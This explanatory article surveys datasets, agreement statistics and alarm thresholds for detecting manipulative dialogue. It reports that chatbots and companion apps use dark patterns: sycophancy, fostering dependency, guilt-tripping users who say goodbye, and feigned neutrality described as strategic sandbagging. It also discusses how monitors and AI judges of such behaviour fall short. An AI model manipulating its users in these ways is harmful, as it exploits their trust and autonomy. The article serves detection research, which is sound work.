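# Labelled datasets and alarm thresholds for detecting manipulative dialogue

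## What a manipulation detector does and why rarity matters

A manipulation detector is a program that estimates how likely it is that one party in a conversation is manipulating another. It gives this estimate as a score, usually between 0 and 1. When the score passes a threshold the operator has chosen, the program raises an alarm, which may send the transcript to a reviewer, show a warning on the screen, or hold a payment until it has a second signature. Developers train and test these programs on a corpus, a collection of conversations that people or language models have labelled.

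Manipulation in dialogue takes three forms. One person may manipulate another directly, as a romance scammer does over months of messages. A person may use AI to manipulate someone, with a cloned voice or messages drafted by a language model. Or an AI system may itself manipulate its user, for instance when a chatbot plays on a user's loneliness to keep the conversation going. Developers need to know which form a detector is for, because that determines whose words it should score. Studies tend to cover one form at a time. For example, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google model as the manipulator in experiments with 10,101 people, but did not cover its use as a tool in other people's influence campaigns.

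Persuasion, broadly defined, is any attempt to change a belief or an action by communication. Akbulut and colleagues divide it by how it works. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons and leaves the other person free to weigh them. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. They treat deception, deliberately causing a false belief, as a special case of manipulation. Coercion removes options by force. A car dealer who shows a buyer the service records is persuading rationally, while one who hides the accident report is deceiving. A dealer who shames the buyer for wanting time to think is manipulating without saying anything false. Locking the door to keep the buyer from leaving is coercion.

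Many cases are harder to classify than the car dealer's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into three families, which define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and finds counterexamples to each. An account that requires hidden influence misses nagging and guilt trips, which are done openly, and nagging involves no trickery either. A graphic picture of a smoker's lungs works on the feelings, yet few people would call it manipulative. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition, so developers have to label their data without one.

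### From a conversation to an alarm

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) includes an invented video call that is a useful example of manipulative dialogue. A caller who claims to be the chief executive asks a finance employee to wire money for a confidential acquisition before the end of the day. The employee asks for the approval form. The caller wants to skip the normal process and promises to send the paperwork afterwards. The employee would rather check with the chief financial officer first. The caller replies that there is no time and the deal will fall apart, and adds, "I'm counting on you."

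An annotator, the person who assigns the labels, can mark this call turn by turn, noting a claim of authority in the opening request, a break with normal procedure in the middle, and urgency and an appeal to commitment at the end. The annotator can also give the whole call one label, manipulative. The transcript and its label form one labelled example. A developer gathers thousands of these examples, including harmless conversations, and trains a model to score the manipulative ones high and the rest low. Instead of training a model, the developer can prompt a general-purpose language model to do the scoring, which researchers call an LLM judge.

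Suppose a similar call comes in and the detector scores it 0.91. The threshold is 0.80, so the alarm correctly goes off. An hour later a real chief executive calls about a real acquisition that closes that evening, and the detector scores the call 0.84, which sets off a false alarm. Ho and colleagues note that each of these tactics on its own is common in legitimate business talk. They ask test builders to pair every attack with a hard negative, a benign call that has the same urgency, authority and requests for money. Raising the threshold to 0.88 would prevent the false alarm, but the detector would then miss a smoother fraudster whose call scores 0.86.

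Comparing alarms with labels sorts all conversations into four groups: manipulative and flagged (true positives, TP), manipulative and not flagged (false negatives, FN), harmless and flagged (false positives, FP), and harmless and not flagged (true negatives, TN). The standard measures are ratios of these counts.

| Term | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, or base rate | Share of all conversations that are truly manipulative | (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) |
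| Recall | Share of manipulative conversations that the detector flags | TP / (TP + FN) |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless conversations that the detector flags | FP / (FP + TN) |
| Precision | Share of flagged conversations that are truly manipulative | TP / (TP + FP) |
| Threshold, *t* | Score above which the detector raises an alarm | alarm if score > *t* |
| Operating point | What a chosen threshold delivers | (false-positive rate at *t*, recall at *t*) |

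Lowering the threshold moves the detector along its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate. The curve starts at (0, 0), where the detector flags no conversations, and ends at (1, 1), where it flags all of them. A detector that flags conversations at random lies on the straight line between those points, so a recall of 90% can't be judged without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

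### Precision when manipulation is rare

Recall depends only on manipulative conversations, and the false-positive rate only on harmless ones. Neither changes with the proportion of manipulative conversations, provided the kinds of conversation within each group stay the same. Precision does change, because it is the share of all alarms that are correct, and those alarms come from both groups.

Take *N* conversations. The manipulative ones number *N* × prevalence, and the detector flags a share of them equal to its recall. The harmless ones number *N* × (1 − prevalence), and the detector flags a share of those equal to its false-positive rate. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms cancels *N* and leaves Bayes' theorem in its everyday form:

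precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

If 1,000 of one million conversations are manipulative, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 900 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 999,000, which makes 49,950 false alarms. Its precision is 900 / 50,850, or 1.8%, so a reviewer would open about 56 transcripts for each real case. On a test set that is half manipulative and half harmless, the same detector has a precision of about 95%.

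| Prevalence | False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 94.7% |
| 1% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47.4% |

*One million conversations, recall 90% throughout.*

Raising recall barely improves precision. A detector that caught all 1,000 cases at the same 5% false-positive rate would have a precision of just under 2%. Keeping recall at 90% and cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to about 47%. The odds that an alarm is correct equal the odds of manipulation before the alarm multiplied by the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate. Here the starting odds are 1 to 999 and the ratio is 90/5, or 18. Perfect recall would raise the ratio only to 20, while the false-positive rate can fall by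 a factor of fifty or a thousand, which raises the ratio by the same factor.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides the problem. The detector in the example is right 95% of the time, but one that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time.

The rate of one in a thousand is an assumption for the arithmetic; measured rates for AI systems are a separate subject. Whether a precision of 8% or 47% is acceptable depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Ho and colleagues remark that more false alarms can be justified when an alarm prompts a callback before a large transfer than when it blocks routine calls. They also warn against taking the false-positive rate from a test full of hard negatives, since ordinary traffic is usually easier. The formula should use the false-positive rate for the traffic the detector will monitor.

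*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), a computer security paper, is the classic statement of this problem for alarm systems. It begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. The paper then imagines a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, its false-alarm rate would have to be as low as one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine, and Axelsson expects that people would then ignore the alarm.

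Axelsson's argument rests partly on how people respond to false alarms. Studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships suggested that people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its signals are false, and then ignore the genuine ones too. A detector's usefulness is therefore limited more by how often it flags harmless events than by how well it spots harmful ones. Several of the systems whose published results Axelsson compared had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. Axelsson conceded that the intrusion figures were guesses, and nobody had yet tested how security staff in particular respond to false alarms, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on either.

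Axelsson also raised the question of which unit to score, which matters especially in dialogue because a detector may score each message or each whole conversation. The rates for one do not apply to the other. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one message in almost 4% of harmless forty-message conversations.

Current detectors of manipulative text flag far more than one in 1,000 clean replies. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, planted ten kinds of covert influence in chatbot replies and asked language models to find them, on a test set that was half manipulated and half clean. In one category, needless refusals presented as caution, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a recall of 99% and a precision of 82%, which implies that it flagged about a fifth of the clean replies. If 5% of replies were manipulated,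 its precision would be near 19%, and if one in 1,000 were, it would be below 0.5%. GPT-4.1 was also given a description of the category. Without one, the later GPT-5.4 flagged 10% of clean replies and missed 27% of manipulated ones, averaged over all ten categories. Some of those false alarms may have been correct detections of manipulation that wasn't planted. But the planted manipulation was overt and confined to a single reply, so detection should be harder in real traffic.

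Precision suffers in the same way wherever people screen for something rare. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. At a realistic prevalence of 2%, the best tool the researchers had not built themselves, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a precision of only about 16% and missed more than half of the invented references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of them but wrongly flagged 16% of the genuine ones, compared with Gemini's 5%, which by the formula gives it a precision of about 10%. A detector can therefore have high precision and still miss most of what it is meant to catch, which is why an operating point needs both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate.

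### What the labels record

Every measure so far takes for granted that someone knows which conversations are truly manipulative. In practice annotators decide, and they differ. The usual yardstick is Cohen's kappa, which Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, explain as the share of agreement that remains once chance agreement is taken out:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

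Po is the observed agreement between two annotators, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Fleiss' kappa is a related measure for more than two annotators, in which Po is the average share of annotator pairs who agree.

When manipulation is rare, annotators often agree by chance. Suppose two annotators label 100 conversations and each marks ten as manipulative, with five in common. They agree on those five and on 85 harmless ones, so Po is 0.90. But two people who each marked a random tenth would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%, of the conversations. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), about 0.44, which is much weaker than "90% agreement" suggests. Kappa also depends on how chance agreement is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for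 medical researchers, lists several definitions. Under the simplest, each annotator tosses a fair coin, so Pe is 0.5 and kappa for the same labels is 0.80.

Annotators can disagree because they read carelessly, because the case is close, or because they have different ideas of what the label should record. One view is that it should record the tactic in the wording, such as guilt-tripping or inventing a deadline, regardless of who is speaking or what happens afterwards. Another is that it should record the speaker's purpose, so a scammer's friendly good-morning message counts as manipulative even though its wording is harmless. Some researchers hold that it should record the effect on the person, in which case the call to the finance employee can't be labelled yet, because it breaks off before the employee decides.

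## The case for labelling tactics in the text

Annotators usually have only a transcript, so they can't ask what the speaker wanted or see what the listener did next. They can label tactics such as guilt-tripping, threats and talk of deadlines, because these appear in the words themselves. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a customer asks when a refund will arrive and the agent doesn't know. The customer answers, "I know your manager. Her name is Jordan, right?" Neither of them mentions a complaint or a dismissal, but an annotator can mark the line where the pressure comes in.

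A label that identifies the tactic in the text also explains the alarm. A reviewer who receives a transcript with only a score of 0.91 has to read all of it to work out what triggered the detector. If the detector names the tactic and highlights the wording, the reviewer can go straight to that line and decide whether the label is right. The same information can be shown to the person in the conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a prototype chat interface that warns users when a chatbot's latest reply may be manipulative. A user who opens a flagged reply sees the relevant words highlighted, the name of the tactic, one sentence on how it may work and a guess at the hidden incentive behind it.

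Researchers labelled tactics in text before they turned to dialogue. In 2020, entrants to SemEval, a yearly competition in which teams test their programs on shared language tasks, had to find the exact passages in news articles that used propaganda techniques, such as loaded language or an appeal to fear, and name each technique. *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) cites an entry to a 2024 SemEval task on persuasion techniques among the forerunners of its own work on chatbots. Most of the dialogue datasets that followed label whole conversations instead of exact passages. This is less work for the annotators, but a detector trained on such labels doesn't learn which line to highlight.

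### Film scripts, reality television and courtrooms

Manipulation is rare in ordinary conversation, so labelling dialogues at random would mean paying annotators to read thousands of harmless ones. Wang and colleagues instead selected likely candidates from a public collection of 220,579 exchanges from 617 film scripts. They kept the dialogues that contained one of 175 phrases common in manipulative talk, such as "nobody cares about me", and added those that a small trained model picked out. Seventeen students then labelled the candidates, with three students assigned to each dialogue. They decided whether the dialogue contained manipulation and, if so, chose up to three of eleven techniques, including intimidation, shaming, feigning innocence and playing the victim. If they saw a victim, they also chose up to two of five vulnerabilities, such as naivety or low self-esteem.

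The corpus, MentalManip, has 4,000 dialogues, of which about 70% are manipulative. The students reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.596 on whether a dialogue was manipulative, which is moderate agreement. They found it harder to agree on the technique. Wang and colleagues accepted a technique label only if at least two of the three students had chosen it, and only 54% of all the dialogues received one. In roughly a quarter of the manipulative dialogues, no two students chose the same technique.

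Wang and colleagues tested detectors on the 2,915 dialogues whose yes-or-no label was unanimous. GPT-4 Turbo, given no examples, was right on 66% of the test portion. A program that called every dialogue manipulative would have scored 69%. The best result came from Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, after further training on MentalManip. It reached 77% accuracy, 84% recall and 83% precision. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 39%. The precision is high only because most of the test dialogues are manipulative.

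Wang and colleagues noticed that language models tended to call a dialogue manipulative when it merely contained swearing or abuse. To measure this, they ran three models on the 899 dialogues that all the annotators had called harmless. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 of them, Llama-2-13B flagged 879 and Llama-2-7B flagged 895. Training Llama-2-13B on seven existing datasets about mental health and toxic speech didn't help, and it still flagged most of the harmless dialogues. People can be angry without manipulating anyone, so a detector's training data must include many non-manipulative quarrels for it to learn the difference.

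There are two reasons not to read these error rates as forecasts. A filter had selected all the harmless dialogues because they looked manipulative, so they are harder to classify than everyday conversation. The models are also from 2023. Newer ones probably raise fewer false alarms, though Srivastav and colleagues still found that GPT-5.4 flagged a tenth of clean chatbot replies.

Ma, Na and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, tried to reduce the misses. Instead of asking GPT-4 for a verdict straight away, they first had it summarise what each speaker was trying to achieve, then gave it the dialogue again with both summaries and asked whether the dialogue contained manipulation. On a sample of MentalManip's unanimous dialogues, missed cases fell from 187 to 130, while false alarms rose from 96 to 110. Recall rose from 69% to 79%,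 and the false-positive rate from about 35% to about 41%. The ratio of recall to the false-positive rate hardly changed, so precision would stay about the same at any given prevalence. An operator who adopted the method would catch more manipulation but have to read proportionally more transcripts.

Ma and colleagues think the trade is worth making in mental health support, where early detection matters most. They also checked the summaries against human judgement on 50 manipulative dialogues, and the summaries identified the manipulator correctly in 82% of them. Their method does not quite fit the idea that tactics can be identified directly from the text, because the model first guesses at the speakers' purposes, though it bases that guess on the transcript alone.

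Film dialogue has its own conventions, so *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) uses more lifelike dialogue from transcripts of *Survivor*, a reality show whose contestants scheme against one another. A language model picked out candidate scenes, and five students labelled each one. The resulting corpus, MultiManip, has 220 group conversations, half of them manipulative, and uses a list of eleven techniques much like MentalManip's. Agreement between the students, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.429. They recognised anger, shaming and persuasion fairly easily but had more difficulty with accusation, denial and feigned innocence.

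Khanna and colleagues tested a two-stage prompting method called SELF-PERCEPT on this corpus. The model first lists what each person says and does, paying attention to mismatches, such as a sigh that accompanies a yes. It then uses the list to infer the speakers' attitudes and name any manipulation techniques. GPT-4o's accuracy at naming the techniques was 27% with a plain question, 39% with a few worked examples added, and 42% with SELF-PERCEPT. On 220 dialogues, the three-point gap between the last two amounts to six or seven conversations. SELF-PERCEPT's advantage over worked examples was larger on MentalManip, where accuracy was 11% with a plain question, 22% with worked examples, and 45% with SELF-PERCEPT.

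Even 45% is low for the step that is supposed to explain the alarm. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to name techniques without examples, only 31% of the names it gave matched the annotators' labels. A reviewer who relied on those names would usually be looking for the wrong technique.

*CLAIM* (Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues, 2025) introduces LegalCon, a corpus of 1,063 courtroom dialogues. Some come from US Supreme Court transcripts and others from television courts such as *The People's Court*, which are staged. Most are around 1,000 words long. Four of the researchers labelled the dialogues with suggestions from language models, and judged 663 (62%) manipulative. They also recorded who the main manipulator was and which of eleven techniques that person used. On a sample of 100 dialogues, agreement between labellers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.68 on whether there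 was manipulation and 0.59 on who was responsible. Agreement on techniques was 0.41, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that can handle several labels at once.

Their detector, CLAIM, is built on Mistral 7B, a small open model. It summarises each speaker's intent, much as Ma and colleagues did, and passes the summaries to four copies of the model with separate jobs: detecting manipulation, naming the manipulator and the techniques, finding evidence in the text, and compiling the answer. CLAIM correctly judged whether manipulation was present in 73% of test dialogues, compared with 61% for Mistral 7B on its own. It picked the right manipulator 61% of the time and the right set of techniques 26%.

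CLAIM's recall of 82% and precision of 76% imply that it flagged about 41% of the harmless dialogues, close to the false-positive rates of intent-aware GPT-4 and Llama-2-13B trained on MentalManip. In all three cases, recall is roughly twice the false-positive rate, so an alarm only roughly doubles the odds that a dialogue is manipulative. If one conversation in 1,000 were manipulative and these rates held, about one alarm in 500 would be correct.

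The corpora have also moved towards more natural speech. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) introduces ReaMent, which started from 102,000 dialogues transcribed from unscripted web videos. Here too, finding candidates required a language model, because manipulation was so rare in the sample.

### Chatbots that influence their users

Much of the work on chatbots uses benchmarks of prompts. Researchers write messages that are likely to draw out a bad reply, send them to many models and count how often each model gives one. These benchmarks measure how chatbots behave, but training a detector requires finished conversations, both manipulative and harmless, each with a reliable label.

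DarkBench is a benchmark of prompts. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, wrote some of its 660 prompts by hand and generated the rest with language models. The prompts cover six dark patterns:

- brand bias, which means favouring the developer's own products
- user retention, or fostering a sense of friendship with the user
- sycophancy
- anthropomorphization, or posing as something other than a chatbot
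- harmful generation
- sneaking, which means altering the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it

Kran and colleagues sent prompts to 14 models and had three language models judge the 9,240 replies. In one prompt, a user asks which chatbot is best. In another, a user with nobody to talk to after a bad day asks the chatbot to be a friend. They report dark patterns in 48% of cases on average, ranging from 13% for sycophancy to 79% for sneaking.

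The 48% depends heavily on the judge. The figure matches GPT-4o's verdicts, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet found dark patterns in 32% of cases and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 43%. Three people also labelled 1,680 of the replies. Kappa between the people and the judges was at least 0.90 for harmful generation, but between 0.42 and 0.56 for sneaking, the pattern with the highest reported rate. Harmful generation is also an odd pattern to include, because a chatbot that writes an essay praising starvation diets at a user's request may do harm but isn't manipulating that user.

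*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark to 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English and to ten categories. The additions include exploiting a user's admitted ignorance and dodging the substance of a question. Two further categories apply only to reasoning models and cover misleading arguments in the thinking these models write out before they answer. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 models and decided each label by a majority vote of three language models. The average rate of dark patterns was 28.2% in Chinese and 28.9% in English. User retention was by far the most common, at over 70% in both languages.

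GPT-4o showed dark patterns in 55% of its replies to DarkBench and in about 20% of its replies to the English prompts of DarkBench+. The two benchmarks use different prompts, categories and judging methods, any of which could explain the gap. Neither figure estimates how often GPT-4o manipulates people in daily use, because the researchers chose the prompts to provoke manipulation. A developer could still train a detector on the replies and the judges' verdicts, but the detector would learn the judges' habits, including their unreliable labelling of sneaking.

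ChatbotManip, by contrast, is a corpus of conversations that people have labelled. Contro and colleagues had three language models write both sides of the dialogues, with the chatbot steering the user towards a particular choice, such as a premium upgrade or a vote in a referendum. In some dialogues they told the chatbot to use one of seven tactics, including guilt-tripping, peer pressure and gaslighting (making people doubt their own memory or perception). In others they told it only to be persuasive, or only to be helpful. Seven annotators then read 553 conversations and rated how strongly they agreed that the chatbot was manipulative and that it used each tactic.

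The annotators saw manipulation in 84% of the conversations written to contain it, 75% of those written to be persuasive and 10% of those written to be helpful. A detector trained on these labels therefore learns what people recognised as manipulation, which doesn't always match what the conversations were written to be.

The 75% figure may mean that models become manipulative when asked to persuade, as Contro and colleagues interpret it, but the annotators may also have been quick to see manipulation in any hard sell. Gaslighting was the tactic they reported most often in the persuasive conversations, at 56%, but also the one they agreed on least by one of the two measures used, Gwet's AC1, a relative of kappa designed for lopsided data. It scored 0.24, compared with 0.79 for peer pressure and 0.80 for manipulation in general. A small model trained on the corpus detected manipulation about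 as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro did without examples, but Contro and colleagues considered neither reliable enough for real-world oversight.

In ChatbotManip, a single model wrote the whole exchange. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead had chatbots converse with a simulated user. Its 1,000 scenarios include one in which a person close to retirement can't decide between safe bonds and a riskier investment. Each of 13 models played the chatbot in every scenario for four turns, with GPT-4o as the user. The chatbot received a hidden goal and a note of the user's weaknesses. GPT-4o then scored the 13,000 dialogues from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, such as false urgency, excessive flattery and emotional blackmail.

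The judge based these scores on both the conversation and the private strategy that the chatbot wrote down before each reply. The judge was instructed to count even "one extra empathetic sentence" as manipulation if the chatbot had planned it, and not to give zeros lightly. A monitor that sees only the conversation can't reproduce labels made this way.

Fourteen people scored 1,680 of the dialogues. After Yue and colleagues put all the scores on a common scale, the correlation between the human scores and the AI judge's was 0.459, which they call strong evidence that the judge is reliable. The correlation is surely not due to chance, but its square is 0.21, so the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human ones. The people also used the scale very differently. Some gave totals anywhere from 0 to 120, while the judge's mostly fell between 20 and 40. An alarm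 threshold tuned to the judge's scores might therefore need to be quite different for a human reviewer.

Annotators agree far better when the question is narrow. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied only the replies that companion apps give when a user says goodbye, and looked for six tactics. The most common, suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, made up 34% of the manipulative replies. Others included implying that the user was neglecting the chatbot, hinting at something the user would miss, and describing physical restraint. Krippendorff's alpha between the two raters ranged from 0.91 to 1 across the apps, and the analysis included only the replies on which both raters agreed.

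The rates varied widely between apps. PolyBuzz used at least one of the tactics in 59% of replies to goodbyes, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. A sixth app, Flourish, never did. The reported average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the average to about 31%. These figures are closer to ordinary use than results from DarkBench's prompts, because every user eventually says goodbye. They still cover only replies to goodbyes, and most messages in a conversation aren't goodbyes.

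The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights organisation, found the same kind of pressure in a 2026 study of dark patterns in chatbots. According to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots*, a companion app called Cute AI begs users to stay and offers them a choice between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". Web designers call this confirmshaming, which means wording the option to decline so that users feel bad for choosing it. Kran and colleagues had left confirmshaming out of DarkBench, reasoning that chatbots rarely do anything like it. A list of tactics covers only what its compilers thought to look for, and a detector trained on it has the same gaps.

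| Resource | Source of the text | Size | What the labels record | Share positive | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MentalManip | Film scripts | 4,000 dialogues | Manipulation, 11 techniques, 5 vulnerabilities | 70% | Kappa 0.60 |
| MultiManip | *Survivor* transcripts | 220 dialogues | Manipulation, 11 techniques | 50% | Kappa 0.43 |
| LegalCon | Real and televised courts | 1,063 dialogues | Manipulation, main manipulator, 11 techniques | 62% | Kappa 0.68 |
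| ChatbotManip | Language models writing both sides | 553 conversations | Manipulation, 7 tactics | About two-thirds | Alpha 0.61 |
| CogManip | Chatbots with simulated users | 13,000 dialogues, 1,680 scored by people | Strength of 15 strategies | No yes-or-no label | Correlation 0.46, judge with people |
| Companion-app goodbyes | Replies from six apps | 200 replies per app | 6 tactics | 37% in five apps, none in the sixth | Alpha 0.91 to 1 |
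| DarkBench | Prompts, with replies from 14 models | 660 prompts | 6 dark patterns | 48% | Kappa 0.70 to 0.75, judges with people |
| DarkBench+ | Prompts, with replies from nearly 40 models | 2,088 prompts | 10 dark patterns | 28% to 29% | Majority vote of three AI judges |

*Agreement is for the yes-or-no question where a corpus has one. Shares for DarkBench and DarkBench+ are the rates at which models showed the patterns.*

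### Honest words that match a tactic

The main objection to tactic labels is that honest and manipulative speakers can use the same words. A doctor who says that a lump needs looking at this week creates urgency and fear, and so does a salesman who says it to sell a worthless scan. If the label records only the wording, it applies to both, and so marks a style of speech without showing whether the speaker did anything wrong.

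Some labels in the corpora can apply to dialogue that isn't manipulative. One of LegalCon's eleven manipulative techniques is persuasion, which Sheshanarayana and colleagues define as influencing beliefs or actions "through reasoning or appealing to their interests". Reasoning with a judge is a lawyer's job, and Akbulut and colleagues call it rational persuasion, the opposite of manipulation. DarkBench counts a friendly answer to a lonely user as a possible dark pattern, but whether it is one surely depends on how the chatbot uses the friendship.

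A result from CogManip is more telling because the researchers changed the chatbot's instructions and measured the effect on the labels. Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open model, to be objective and complete and to respect the user's autonomy. Its scores for emotional blackmail and for fostering dependency fell, but its scores rose for obfuscation and for "strategic sandbagging", which means hiding a preference behind a show of neutrality. Real and feigned neutrality look much the same in text, and Yue and colleagues suggest that the model was merely phrasing things more cautiously.

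One reply is to include what makes a tactic wrong in its definition. CogManip defines false urgency as *groundless* panic about time or scarcity, and LegalCon's definition of gaslighting involves denying the *truth*. These definitions exclude a doctor whose urgent warning is justified. But the annotator then has to judge whether the panic is groundless, and the transcript often doesn't contain the facts needed to decide.

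How much facts outside the text matter depends on the tactic. "Still leave cruelly" is objectionable whatever the facts about the app or the user, and belittling someone is similar. Judging denial or feigned innocence requires knowing whether the speaker is telling the truth. The results for individual techniques fit this division fairly well. The *Survivor* annotators had trouble with denial and feigned innocence but little with shaming. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo name techniques in MentalManip, its precision was 47% for shaming, 48% for intimidation and 54% for displays of anger, but only 18% for both denial and feigned innocence. Rarity explains some of the difference but not all of it, because displays of anger were rarer in the corpus than denial. Guilt-tripping fits less well, because it seems to depend only on the wording, yet the ChatbotManip annotators reached an AC1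 of only 0.36 on it.

Sometimes the missing fact is elsewhere in the conversation. In *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, Deol, Contro and Brandao generated 630 dialogues in which a chatbot recommends a product, and had their detectors distinguish requested recommendations from unrequested ones. The sentence that names the product may be identical in both cases. An annotator can tell them apart by reading the earlier turns, and in principle a detector can too if it scores the whole dialogue rather than one message at a time.

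A more modest reply is to treat the tactic as a reason to investigate and leave the verdict to someone who can find out more. If an alarm is labelled "urgency", the reviewer knows to ask whether the deadline exists, which a phone call may settle. This keeps the benefits of tactic labels, but someone has to check every honest deadline that sets off an alarm. Developers can reduce the number of these checks by including honest deadlines among the harmless training examples, as Ho and colleagues recommend for test sets. They can't eliminate them, because any detector that reads only the transcript must give a fraudster and an honest caller the same score when they use the same words.

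## The case for labelling the speaker's purpose: scams, grooming and social engineering

Even when a fraudster and an honest caller use the same words, an annotator can tell them apart by finding out who they are. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a study of Korean telephone scams, includes a call that opens politely. The caller gives a name and a department at the Seoul Central District Prosecutors' Office, explains that the matter concerns identity theft, and asks whether the listener knows a certain person. An annotator looking for tactics could mark only the claim of authority, which a real investigator would also make. If the annotator knows that the caller is a scammer, they can label the whole call manipulative without weighing its tone.

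A label for the speaker's purpose records a fact about the speaker, so two annotators who know that fact will give the same label. Such labels also cover attacks whose wording seems innocent, and nobody has to list the tactics beforehand. A detector trained on them might learn that a vague job offer followed by a request for a date of birth is a warning sign, although neither appears on a list of manipulative techniques. Its only input is still the text, but scams and grooming unfold over many messages, and the longer a fraudster talks, the less likely it is that an honest person would have said all the same things.

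### How researchers know the purpose

A conviction is the firmest evidence of a speaker's purpose. Volunteers from the Perverted Justice Foundation posed as children in public chat rooms and helped the authorities convict adults who approached them. The foundation published the chats, and ended its decoy operations in 2019. In *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*, Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021) found that nearly all research on detecting grooming relies on these logs of real groomers talking to adult decoys, because privacy and criminal law keep researchers from obtaining chats with real children.

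Victims' reports are far more plentiful. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) started from 177,989 reports on the scam tracker of the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation. One language model picked out the reports that described a conversation with several turns. Another divided each conversation into stages and named the psychological techniques the scammer used. The resulting dataset contains 11,573 scams of 20 kinds. The label depends on what the victim reported, and the dialogue is a reconstruction. For example, a victim may report that the scammer threatened to suspend an account, but often doesn't record the scammer's exact words.

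Scam-baiting also captures the wording. For *Honeypot LLM*, a thesis at TU Wien, Eder (2025) set up social media profiles to attract fraudsters and had GPT-4o play the potential victim on Instagram, Telegram and email. Simple classifiers trained on the resulting Scam Conversation Corpus also worked on an older scam-baiting dataset, but those trained on the older dataset did not work on Eder's. The labels are less certain than ones based on convictions, because no court has judged the suspected fraudsters.

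In a simulation, researchers choose the speaker's purpose. They instruct one language model to pose as a recruiter and obtain a stranger's bank details, instruct another to recruit honestly, and label the two conversations accordingly. Each label costs almost nothing, which explains why so many corpora are synthetic. *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes four public collections of generated scam dialogue, including one that assigns the person receiving the call one of eight personalities. However, a simulated label reflects the model's instructions, which the model may not have followed.

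### PAN-2012: finding predators among ordinary users

The best-known test built on the Perverted Justice logs is *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* (2012), a competition at PAN, a series of workshops on plagiarism, authorship and the misuse of social software. The 16 teams that entered had to pick out the predators among all the users in a collection of chats, then find the lines most typical of predatory behaviour.

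*Combining Psycho-linguistic, Content-based and Chat-based Features to Detect Predation in Chatrooms* (Parapar, Losada and Barreiro, 2014) describes how the organisers assembled the collection. The predators' chats came from Perverted Justice. The hard negatives came from Omegle, a site that connected anonymous strangers, many of whom engaged in consensual cybersex. General discussion came from Internet Relay Chat (IRC) logs. The organisers split conversations at breaks of more than 25 minutes and aimed to keep only segments of up to 150 messages, which gave about 222,000 segments.

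The dataset includes few predators, to imitate real chat traffic. The training data contained 142 predators among 97,671 users, and the test data 254 among about 218,700, so roughly one user in 800 was a predator. Segments from grooming chats made up 2.6% of the total. By contrast, in most corpora labelled by tactic, at least half of the material is manipulative.

The organisers ranked the teams by F0.5, a score that combines precision and recall but gives more weight to precision. The general formula is

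F-beta = (1 + beta²) × precision × recall / (beta² × precision + recall)

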